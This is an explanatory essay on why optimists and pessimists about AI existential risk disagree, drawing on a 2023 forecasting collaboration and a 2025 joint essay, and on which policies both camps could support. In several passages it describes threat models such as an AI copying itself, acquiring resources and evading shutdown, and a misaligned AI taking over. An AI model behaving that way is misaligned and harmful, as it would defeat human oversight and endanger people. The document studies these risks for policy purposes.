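# How to act on AI risk when the disagreement does not come down to a few questions

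## What diffuse disagreement is, and the evidence for it

The debate over AI risk is about whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and what people should do to prevent it. After years of argument, people remain very far apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's machine learning, who holds that it is effectively zero. Below, "optimists" are people who think an AI-caused catastrophe is unlikely, and "pessimists" are people who think it is a serious likelihood.

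An optimist and a pessimist who want to make progress on their disagreement often look for a crux, which is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) gives an invented example. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%, and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it does not. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Once they see the growth figures in 2030, they will mostly agree about the risk.

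Diffuse disagreement is spread over many small differences and background assumptions, so settling any one question closes little of the gap. The assumptions tend to form connected sets, or worldviews. Someone who believes that the world mostly changes slowly, and who distrusts long chains of argument, will bring both attitudes to many separate judgments about AI, such as how soon it will arrive, how quickly firms will adopt it, and whether a government would notice trouble in time.

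The difference matters to anyone with money or a career to commit. Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to put a large sum into AI safety. If the dispute turns on one crux, it may make sense to fund research on that question, or to hold the money until it is answered, because nearly everyone will then agree on what to do. If the disagreement is diffuse, the answer will leave the two camps about as far apart as before, and the foundation will have lost the years it spent waiting. A graduate student choosing a field is in a worse position still, because a career is harder to postpone than a grant.

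### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The closest thing to a test of whether disagreement about AI risk is diffuse or comes down to a few questions began with a forecasting tournament in 2022. The participants included specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of accurate short-run prediction. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organizers gave both groups incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

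Readers objected that the participants had a dozen other topics to cover, that engagement had tailed off, and that the superforecasters might never have seen a good argument for worrying about AI. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive follow-up, an adversarial collaboration. This protocol requires opponents to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

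Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organizers expected them to give a figure above 10%. Over eight weeks, the skeptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned a median of 31. The skeptics read essays making the case for worry and could question specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and the foundation Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarize each other's position and then propose cruxes.

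Everyone forecast the same strictly defined event. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the human population stays below one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. An AI that killed nine people in ten would not count if the survivors rebuilt, so someone who gave a low probability could still expect AI to do great harm.

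| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried skeptic ended the project with a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. The concerned group's median fell by five points, but little of that was due to persuasion. Six of the group's eleven members lowered their forecasts, and three of those six attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, which came out shortly before the project began. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the discussions, about how often other species have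 gone extinct since humans arose.

Adversarial collaborations rarely convert participants to the other side, whatever the field. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and about 41% gave answers too qualified to classify. The failure to converge on AI is therefore not unusual. But those scholars could at least test their disagreements by running studies together, which is not possible for disagreements about the world in 2100.

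### What failed to explain the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides had not properly heard each other, or that the participants were not good enough. To check, the organizers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Skeptics said that extinction needs many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real cases. The concerned participants listed nearly the same points for the skeptics' side. The skeptics also correctly reported the concerned side's arguments that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) is an unsolved technical problem and that commercial incentives push developers away from caution.

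The report rates this evidence "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because a person can recite an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants on both sides complained that the others were still misreading them. Three of the eleven concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the skeptics.

A rival explanation is that experts disagree because many of them don't know the field of AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey that cites Yampolskiy and LeCun, found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them are also the least worried. If unfamiliarity is the cause, teaching should reduce the disagreement. The 2023 project came close to testing this, and 80 hours of reading and debate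 moved the median skeptic's estimate by two hundredths of a percentage point. That doesn't cleanly refute the explanation, because most of the skeptics were forecasters rather than machine-learning researchers. But the causation behind the survey's correlation could easily run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

The next explanation was that the groups expected different things in the near future, and that events would settle the disagreement. Participants and staff proposed about 250 candidate cruxes, nearly all resolving by 2030. The organizers collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

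Most of the gap between the two groups remained. The best near-term question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade being shut down. The skeptics' median forecast was 1% and the concerned group's was 25%, yet knowing the answer would close only about 5% of the disagreement in expectation. Several common questions in public debate had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether US growth would average more than 4% a year up to 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI models before their release.

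The concerned group would also respond mostly to news about alignment research, while the skeptics would respond mostly to the development of extremely lethal technologies or to real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. So a funder who paid to answer one group's leading question would often not change the other group's view. The disagreement looks diffuse more because of this difference than because of the 5% figure.

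### Where the groups parted

Rosenberg and colleagues found more agreement about the long term than one would expect from the headline numbers. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outdo humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, with a median of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. The organizers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years: extinction, a halving of the population, or average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10. The skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

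The two groups disagree more about timing. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of one of those outcomes happening before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the remaining eight centuries. The skeptics' figures for the same periods were 7.6%, 12% and 20% (each is a separate median, so they do not add up to 30%). When the organizers asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force deciding the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never".

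The agreement about the risk over a thousand years is real, but it is less useful to a funder than it seems. Someone who expects the danger mainly after 2200 can reasonably leave most of the work to people who will know far more about it, but someone who expects it by 2045 cannot.

Those dates reflect several distinct beliefs. The skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays in adoption. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, while the concerned group gave 4%. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead them to kill people, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very capable machine, and how well society would respond to warnings.

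Explosive growth settled the argument between Alice and Bob because they already agreed on what it would show. The real participants did not agree, which kept the question from working as a crux for them. The clearest example is a long-run question the organizers asked, whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2070. The concerned gave this a median of 43% and the skeptics 2%, with no overlap between the groups. Within both groups, however, participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The other eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, because an economy growing that fast might be evidence that people had learned to control the machines.

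The last explanation is that the groups hold different worldviews, and that AI is only one of the subjects on which they therefore disagree. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity improbable. The concerned started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent species such as large mammals often die out. The concerned were also willing to give weight to a theoretical argument with several steps, a kind of argument the skeptics doubted was much use for forecasting.

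Both sides used the same form of argument. Skeptics would list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply their probabilities, and get a small chance of extinction. Concerned participants would do the same with the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and get a small chance of survival. One concerned participant named these habits "default-success" and "default-failure". Each calculation is valid given its starting point, and nobody can tell which starting point to use from facts about next year's AI models.

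The skeptics and the concerned also differed in whose judgment they trusted. The median skeptic's forecast would move most on news that superforecasters as a group had become more worried. For the concerned, one of the most informative events would be prominent alignment researchers halving their estimates of the danger, but seven of the nine skeptics who considered that event said it would not change their forecast at all.

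Many small differences can add up to a large disagreement. The closing medians, 20% and 0.12%, are odds of 1 to 4 and roughly 1 to 830, which differ by a factor of about 200. Suppose the two sides differ on eight separate judgments, and each one makes the pessimist's odds about twice the optimist's. Together these would be enough to produce the whole gap, and settling one would still leave the two sides about a hundredfold apart. This is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real structure of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues say they based their account of worldviews on watching how participants reasoned, and that a detailed analysis was outside the scope of the project. Their account therefore has the weakest support of the four findings, although it explains the most.

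Other work also suggests that the disagreement is diffuse. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what prominent optimists and pessimists said on the Lex Fridman podcast, attributes the dispute more to differences over causal models, forecasts and what intelligence and control are than to moral values. It also looks for a single question underlying each debate, which doesn't quite fit this picture, though a question as broad as what control means may amount to a worldview. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* defends the view that AI will spread through society much as earlier technologies did. It has one section on why it is hard to find a middle ground with the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, and another on how hard it is to understand one worldview from inside another. The two groups of writers nevertheless wrote a joint essay in 2025.

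People within the same camp also disagree with each other. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a researcher interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, all of whom took existential risk from AI seriously to some degree. Seven at least partly accepted the standard story of a takeover by a misaligned AI system, and two rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of that time, and four did not. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise concluded that they had probably measured many sets of views rather than two.

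### How much weight the result can bear

The sample was small, at twenty-two people, and the organizers picked them for being far apart, so the medians don't show how opinion divides among experts in general. Open Philanthropy, which makes grants to reduce AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff recommended concerned participants and much of the skeptics' reading. Open Philanthropy therefore had a stake in the subject, but it is hard to see how that would have produced a finding so inconvenient for anyone hoping to persuade skeptics.

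The forecasts were shaky. One question was whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on it, they said such events would raise their median estimate of catastrophe to 37%. When they spent an hour on it, they said 17%, which was below their starting estimate. One of them gave 90% and another 6%. The participants were also bad at predicting what would change their minds. Most of the concerned group did not expect new AI policies to affect their forecasts much, but several later lowered those forecasts because of the political reaction to GPT-4. If people cannot say in advance what will change their minds, asking them is an unreliable way to find cruxes, and there may be more room for convergence than the study suggests.

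All of this dates from the spring of 2023, before the progress of 2024 to 2026. Some of the tournament's earlier forecasts have since resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of its 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, against 24.6% from the domain experts. They had also given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across all 38 questions, though, accuracy had almost no correlation with how high or low a person's long-run risk estimates were, so this first batch of results did not show whose view of 2100 to trust. This comparison is crude, because many of the questions concerned climate technology or weapons.

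The study also leaves open whether a large crux exists. The organizers restricted their search almost entirely to questions resolving by 2030, which leaves out seven of the decades in dispute. They also did not ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together, though a run of small surprises might change someone's mind when no single one would. In addition, a coherent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so a skeptic at 0.1% can allow at most a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%. Any question will therefore look weak to such a person beforehand, even one whose answer would greatly change their estimate. Failing to find a large crux in eight weeks is some evidence, but not proof, that the disagreement is diffuse.

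The disagreement is wider on some questions than on others. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion under the heading *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and domain experts have so far been relatively aligned on AI's contribution to biological and cyber risk, and on which safeguards work.

Many of the skeptics did not think of themselves as relaxed about AI. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another held that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Those figures are close to the median forecasts that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which were 1% among skeptics and 32% among concerned participants. The remark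 is one person's opinion, and it cannot hold for every policy, since a very burdensome measure might be justified at 25% but not at 1%. But the two camps could act together on less burdensome measures without first agreeing on the number.

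## Doing what optimists and pessimists both support

An optimist and a pessimist can want the same measure for different reasons. For example, both may support a law that requires AI developers to report serious accidents to a government office. The optimist may want it because regulators learn from accidents, as they do in aviation, and the pessimist because a small failure could be the only warning before a large one. A legislature can pass the law without knowing how likely either of them thinks a catastrophe is. If people seldom change their minds about AI risk, as the 2023 collaboration suggests, looking for measures like this one lets them act now while they still disagree.

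Lawyers call an agreement incompletely theorized when people settle what to do but leave open the principle that would justify it. The idea comes from constitutional law, where judges can agree on a verdict without agreeing on a theory of the constitution. It also helps to explain how governments with very different philosophies could adopt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Bridging the gap* (Maas and Stix, 2021) proposed using such agreements in AI policy. It addressed a related dispute between people who worry about what AI already does, such as spreading bias or enabling surveillance, and people who worry about much more powerful future systems.

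Maas and Stix recommend such agreements when the theoretical dispute looks intractable and both sides share an urgent practical problem. A dispute can look intractable because nothing is likely to settle it soon or because there is no time to reason it through. The 2023 collaboration is good evidence that the dispute over AI risk looks intractable in this sense. Urgency is harder to establish, because optimists and pessimists disagree about that too, and Maas and Stix admit that they are assuming it. In practice, optimists often have another reason to act quickly, such as fraud or cyberattacks happening this year, and that is enough for the agreement to work.

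One of their examples is software that authorities use to steer what people see and do. People worried about the present want to limit it because it manipulates workers and citizens today. Those worried about the distant future also want limits, because a ruling party might use it to make its own values permanent. Both groups can support the same privacy and transparency rules.

Maas and Stix also argue that experts who quarrel in public lose influence. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. Nanotechnology researchers argued with each other in the press in 2003, and the public came away with a caricature of a field split in two. Two hand-picked cases are weak evidence, though, and the United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to sign the treaty.

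In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced AI systems. Some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's harms, but who thought the letter focused too much on speculative harms. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas advise people in each camp to act as "surprising validators", who speak up when they agree with the other side. Otherwise, people who agree may all keep quiet because each fears being the only one.

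### The joint essay of November 2025

Six writers followed that advice in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Three of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates rapidly. Two others, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its effects will take decades to unfold. The sixth, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, brought the others together and wrote the first draft.

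The project grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini attended. For two days the participants looked for claims about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. They did disagree about the long-term future.

This fits the 2023 collaboration, in which near-term questions explained little of the gap between the groups. It also helps policymakers, since people with similar expectations for the next few years can plan for those years together. But two people who agree on what 2028 will look like may still disagree about what to do that year if one of them is preparing for a catastrophe in 2032.

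The six writers frame their disagreement around strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, and faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI arriving within the next decade would not be normal at all. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it is more likely than not to arrive in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will build it in a laboratory by making language models larger, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which limits how fast it can be developed. They accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within a decade.

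The writers then list six policy points on which they agree. The first concerns alignment, which they consider unsolved for current systems. They want research on it, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and to understand what happens inside a neural network. They also want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and never to give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but expect other means of control to manage AI's effects. The other camp agrees about weaker systems but expects those other means to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so a great deal would then depend on alignment. Both camps would fund alignment research but would probably disagree about its share of a safety budget.

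Optimists and pessimists also agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as data centers, nuclear weapons or government decisions. The pessimists think it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, after rigorous demonstrations that it is aligned or under adequate control, though they consider that a long way off. The optimists Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing the work of controlling AI, and expect it to take up a growing share of their jobs.

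The camps' reasons differ most over what the essay calls a secret intelligence explosion. Leading AI companies plan to automate their own research. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect this to set off rapid gains in capabilities, as each generation of AI builds a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold those gains back. All of them think that rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous, and that companies should quickly publish what they know about capabilities, safety methods and incidents. Such rules could expose the event the pessimists most fear, and they would also help the optimists find out if they are wrong, since the optimists have conceded that success at automating AI research would make it more likely their whole thesis is mistaken.

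The same reasoning supports the transparency measures. The writers want developers to disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe, and independent auditors to test frontier systems during and after training. They also call for stronger whistleblower protection and legal safe harbors that let outside researchers test models without fear of a lawsuit. They say governments should hire people who can evaluate models and follow the industry, and should coordinate defenses that AI companies cannot put in place themselves.

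Their remaining point is that diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, is generally good. It brings benefits, teaches people what AI can and can't do, and gives defenders better tools against cyberattacks. *AI 2027* warns of disaster, yet its writers share this view. They and their co-authors do not, however, recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

### How the shared forecasts have held up

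Most of the forecasts in the joint essay are hard to get wrong, because an outcome can be possible whether or not it happens. The writers thought it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

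They also expected that by early 2029 strong AGI would probably not have arrived, the world would look basically as it did in 2025, people would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science on its own.

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, that last forecast failed within a year. In October 2026 *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams) refuted two standard assumptions about the least time a computer needs for certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the researchers simplified and strengthened. In November three other computer scientists published a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they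 wrote that AI had generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, also appeared that month and was found with AI.

Part of the forecast is still defensible, because AI has done less well where success is hard to verify. Checking whether a drug works, for example, takes a trial. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers that AI agents wrote on open-ended AI research. But the six writers had made no exception for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

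Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation about jobs has done better so far. In May 2026 they returned to the subject in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had pointed out that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation.

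A forecast shared by people who disagree about nearly everything should count as doubly confirmed only if they reached it independently. In 2025 both camps were looking at the same models and benchmarks, and some of them had spent two days in a room looking for differences, so they could easily share a blind spot. Both groups in the forecasting tournament had likewise underestimated AI progress.

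A joint forecast also doesn't show how firmly each person holds it. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the 2029 forecast because they did not expect strong AGI soon. The other three agreed "only barely", and might not have agreed six months earlier. Since April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. The pessimists' forecasts had been moving closer to the optimists' shortly before AI began making discoveries sooner than either camp expected.

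It is less clear which camp the error supports. Faster progress seems to favor the pessimists, but Narayanan and Kapoor had written in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view, because they predict slow effects on society even if capabilities advance rapidly. Great advances in mathematics alongside ordinary employment figures are consistent with that prediction. The episode should still count somewhat against their view. They had predicted that AI would far outperform people, as it does in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks, and parts of mathematical research may be becoming such tasks.

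The case for a policy measure depends on why each side supported it. If both supported it only because they expected several more quiet years, the case is now weaker. The six points in the joint essay mostly don't depend on a particular date, since each camp has its own reasons for them. But the timetable for carrying them out may be wrong, and a government that planned to have its AI experts in place by 2029 should probably hire them sooner.

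### Resilience and the reduction of uncertainty

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also propose a policy program for when experts cannot agree on how likely the risks are. They base it on the claim that technology causes change in stages, with delays at each one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people learn to use them, and organizations then rearrange their work. Electricity did little for American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. If AI's benefits and harms arise mostly when people use it, society has many opportunities to intervene after a model is built.

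People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable AI will acquire great power, and they try to make sure it will use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to prevent any AI system from acquiring that much power, however capable it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor are unwilling to base policy on estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, explains that an insurer can set prices from records of past losses, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. The unsteady forecasts in the 2023 collaboration give their position some support. They would make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. Governments would fund research into risks that arise when people use AI, monitor those risks, and treat gathering evidence as an achievement rather than a preliminary step.

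For catastrophic risks their main answer is resilience, society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever or whatever causes it. They sort resilience measures into four kinds:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and policy skills that any defense needs
- taking steps that help whatever course AI takes
- taking steps that make sense only if AI remains under human control

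A pessimist could accept much of the first three. The fourth depends on an assumption that pessimists doubt, so it belongs to the optimists' own program.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They expanded on this in their reply to Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

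They mainly criticize nonproliferation, the attempt to limit dangerous AI capabilities to a few actors. Nuclear nonproliferation has been somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think AI has no such bottleneck, and anyone can download models that are only months behind the best. If restrictions delay the spread of these capabilities by only a few months, people will need to strengthen their defenses in that time.

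For biological attacks, they point out that a would-be attacker with an AI's advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can therefore require better screening of synthetic DNA orders and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. In computer security, software that finds flaws far faster than people can has been freely available for years, and it became a standard tool for defenders. But that transition was painful, and they expect the transition to AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

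The argument for resilience is strongest for misuse by people and less persuasive for an AI system that pursues its own goals, the danger that most concerns many pessimists. Resilience also requires a lot from government. Restricting a few companies may take one order from a president, while resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not known for being good at this.

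By November 2026 their position had changed somewhat. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani to announce a new research organization, charts views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many AI company leaders take only the power seriously. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow AI down because they expect it to overcome every obstacle. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and defend existing institutions against change. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. For example, if slow clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs, they would ask how to make trials faster and more efficient.

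Narayanan and Kapoor still believe that human and organizational change will set the pace, that alignment is one defense among many, and that resilience is the most neglected defense. In 2025 they had given little space to AI that automates AI research, but measuring progress toward it is now the first item on their research agenda, because they want early warning of its effects. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call for "dramatic institutional change". They have moved closer to the pessimists on what to watch for, though not on what to do about it, and the two sides could now work together on more.

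### Shared aims

Other researchers have looked for agreement on aims rather than on measures. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, published by the research institute RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI, and that each depends on the other. People must be able to live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their own lives, and rival powers must keep the world stable enough for anyone to build such an arrangement.

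Even rival governments might accept aims like these. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper for a center at Fudan University, highlights its claim that Washington and Beijing both want to keep the power to decide their own course. But an advocate of a global pause and an advocate of winning the race could both endorse that aim, each believing that the other's plan would defeat it. Predd and colleagues hope to turn polarized debates toward concrete strategies, but people will disagree about those strategies.

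Other RAND work shows that resilience has supporters outside both camps. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for it as part of a competitive national strategy. A senator who is concerned about China but not about human extinction could vote for stronger hospital networks on those grounds. But people who support resilience for strategic reasons may also want measures that one of the camps opposes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes measures to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. These include new capabilities to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, which a pessimist who fears an arms race might refuse to support.

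### Disagreement over cost, strictness and priority

Critics can object that this kind of agreement is mostly verbal. People who all support "transparency" can still disagree about what companies must disclose, how much it may cost them, and what else the government should put off to enforce it. Maas and Stix distinguish a policy, such as a certification scheme that names its safety tests, from a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development, which commits nobody to anything. They think a vague agreement could be worse than none, because people stop debating their differences without getting a policy.

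The joint essay is more specific than that. It calls for independent auditors to test frontier systems, but it does not settle what should happen when a system fails. If the government can then block the system's release, the audit works as a license, and Kapoor and Narayanan have warned against licensing that gives governments continuing authority over which models companies may release. If failure has no consequences, a pessimist may see little value in the audit.

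Optimists and pessimists who support the same measure can still disagree about how strict it should be. Suppose that each tightening of an audit rule costs more than the last and removes less risk. The closing medians in the 2023 collaboration were 20% for pessimists and 0.12% for optimists. If both sides expect the rule to remove the same share of the risk and think a catastrophe equally bad, a pessimist will see about 170 times as much benefit in it as an optimist does, and will want to keep tightening long after the optimist wants to stop. They agree on everything up to the optimist's stopping point, so the shared version of a measure is usually the optimist's version. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, compares preparing for fast AI progress to buying a fire extinguisher for a house you don't expect to burn down. The comparison works because extinguishers are cheap,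 and few people would accept the same reasoning for something as expensive as rebuilding the house in concrete.

The camps also have different priorities. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". Diffusion is half of that advice, whereas Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen only agree that it is generally good. Support from both camps also doesn't show that a proposal would work. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh warns that some proposals look great at first but fail when one traces their effects through a detailed scenario.

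These objections are sound, but they are mostly reasons to make agreements more precise. Two people who draft an audit rule together will soon discover whether they disagree about who pays, what the auditors may see, or who can stop a release. These questions are narrower than the odds of extinction, and legislators regularly settle ones like them. A modest measure can also make a stricter one possible later. Auditors who already have trained staff and access to the models could enforce a tougher rule within months if evidence of danger grew, and until then the optimist would have accepted only the modest one. This reply fails where a weak measure does harm, as an audit would if it persuaded people that a dangerous system was safe.

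Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that even the easy measures will be very hard to carry out, and that if people cannot manage those, there is little hope for the radical ones that many pessimists want. Events up to the spring of 2026 support the first claim. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, audits or safe harbors, although experts in both camps wanted all three.

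On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and whoever writes them will have to decide how strict they should be.

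## Dividing money and effort among worldviews

The measures that optimists and pessimists both support are usually the milder ones, and a funder with a large budget may have money left after paying for them. It can divide some of that money between projects that make sense only if the pessimists are right and projects that make sense only if the optimists are. This is a form of worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each of several worldviews instead of only the one that seems most likely.

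### The original argument

Open Philanthropy, which paid for the 2023 collaboration, set out this approach in 2016, when it was choosing among causes as different as malaria, factory farming and global catastrophes. By the estimates it used, bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns to get hens out of cages could buy the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. A donor who values a year of hen life as much as a year of human life will conclude that the hen campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets, while one who thinks hens do not suffer in a way that matters will conclude that the campaigns do no good.

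One response is to put everything into the worldview with the highest expected value. An investor who concentrates money this way may go bankrupt, but a foundation faces no comparable penalty, and Open Philanthropy wanted to do the most good on average even at the risk of doing none. If one worldview's projects would be 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that the worldview is right may justify giving it everything.

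Open Philanthropy's main reason for spreading its money anyway was diminishing returns. It guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal grants and ten causes, each favored by a different worldview. A single grant does five units of good in the best cause and one unit in any of the other nine. One grant to each cause does 14 units of good, while all ten grants to the best cause do only 10. The case for spreading is stronger if the estimates could be badly wrong, because any cause might then be far better than it looks, which brings the ten closer to equal in expectation. If they were exactly equal, spreading would do five times as much good as giving all ten grants to one cause.

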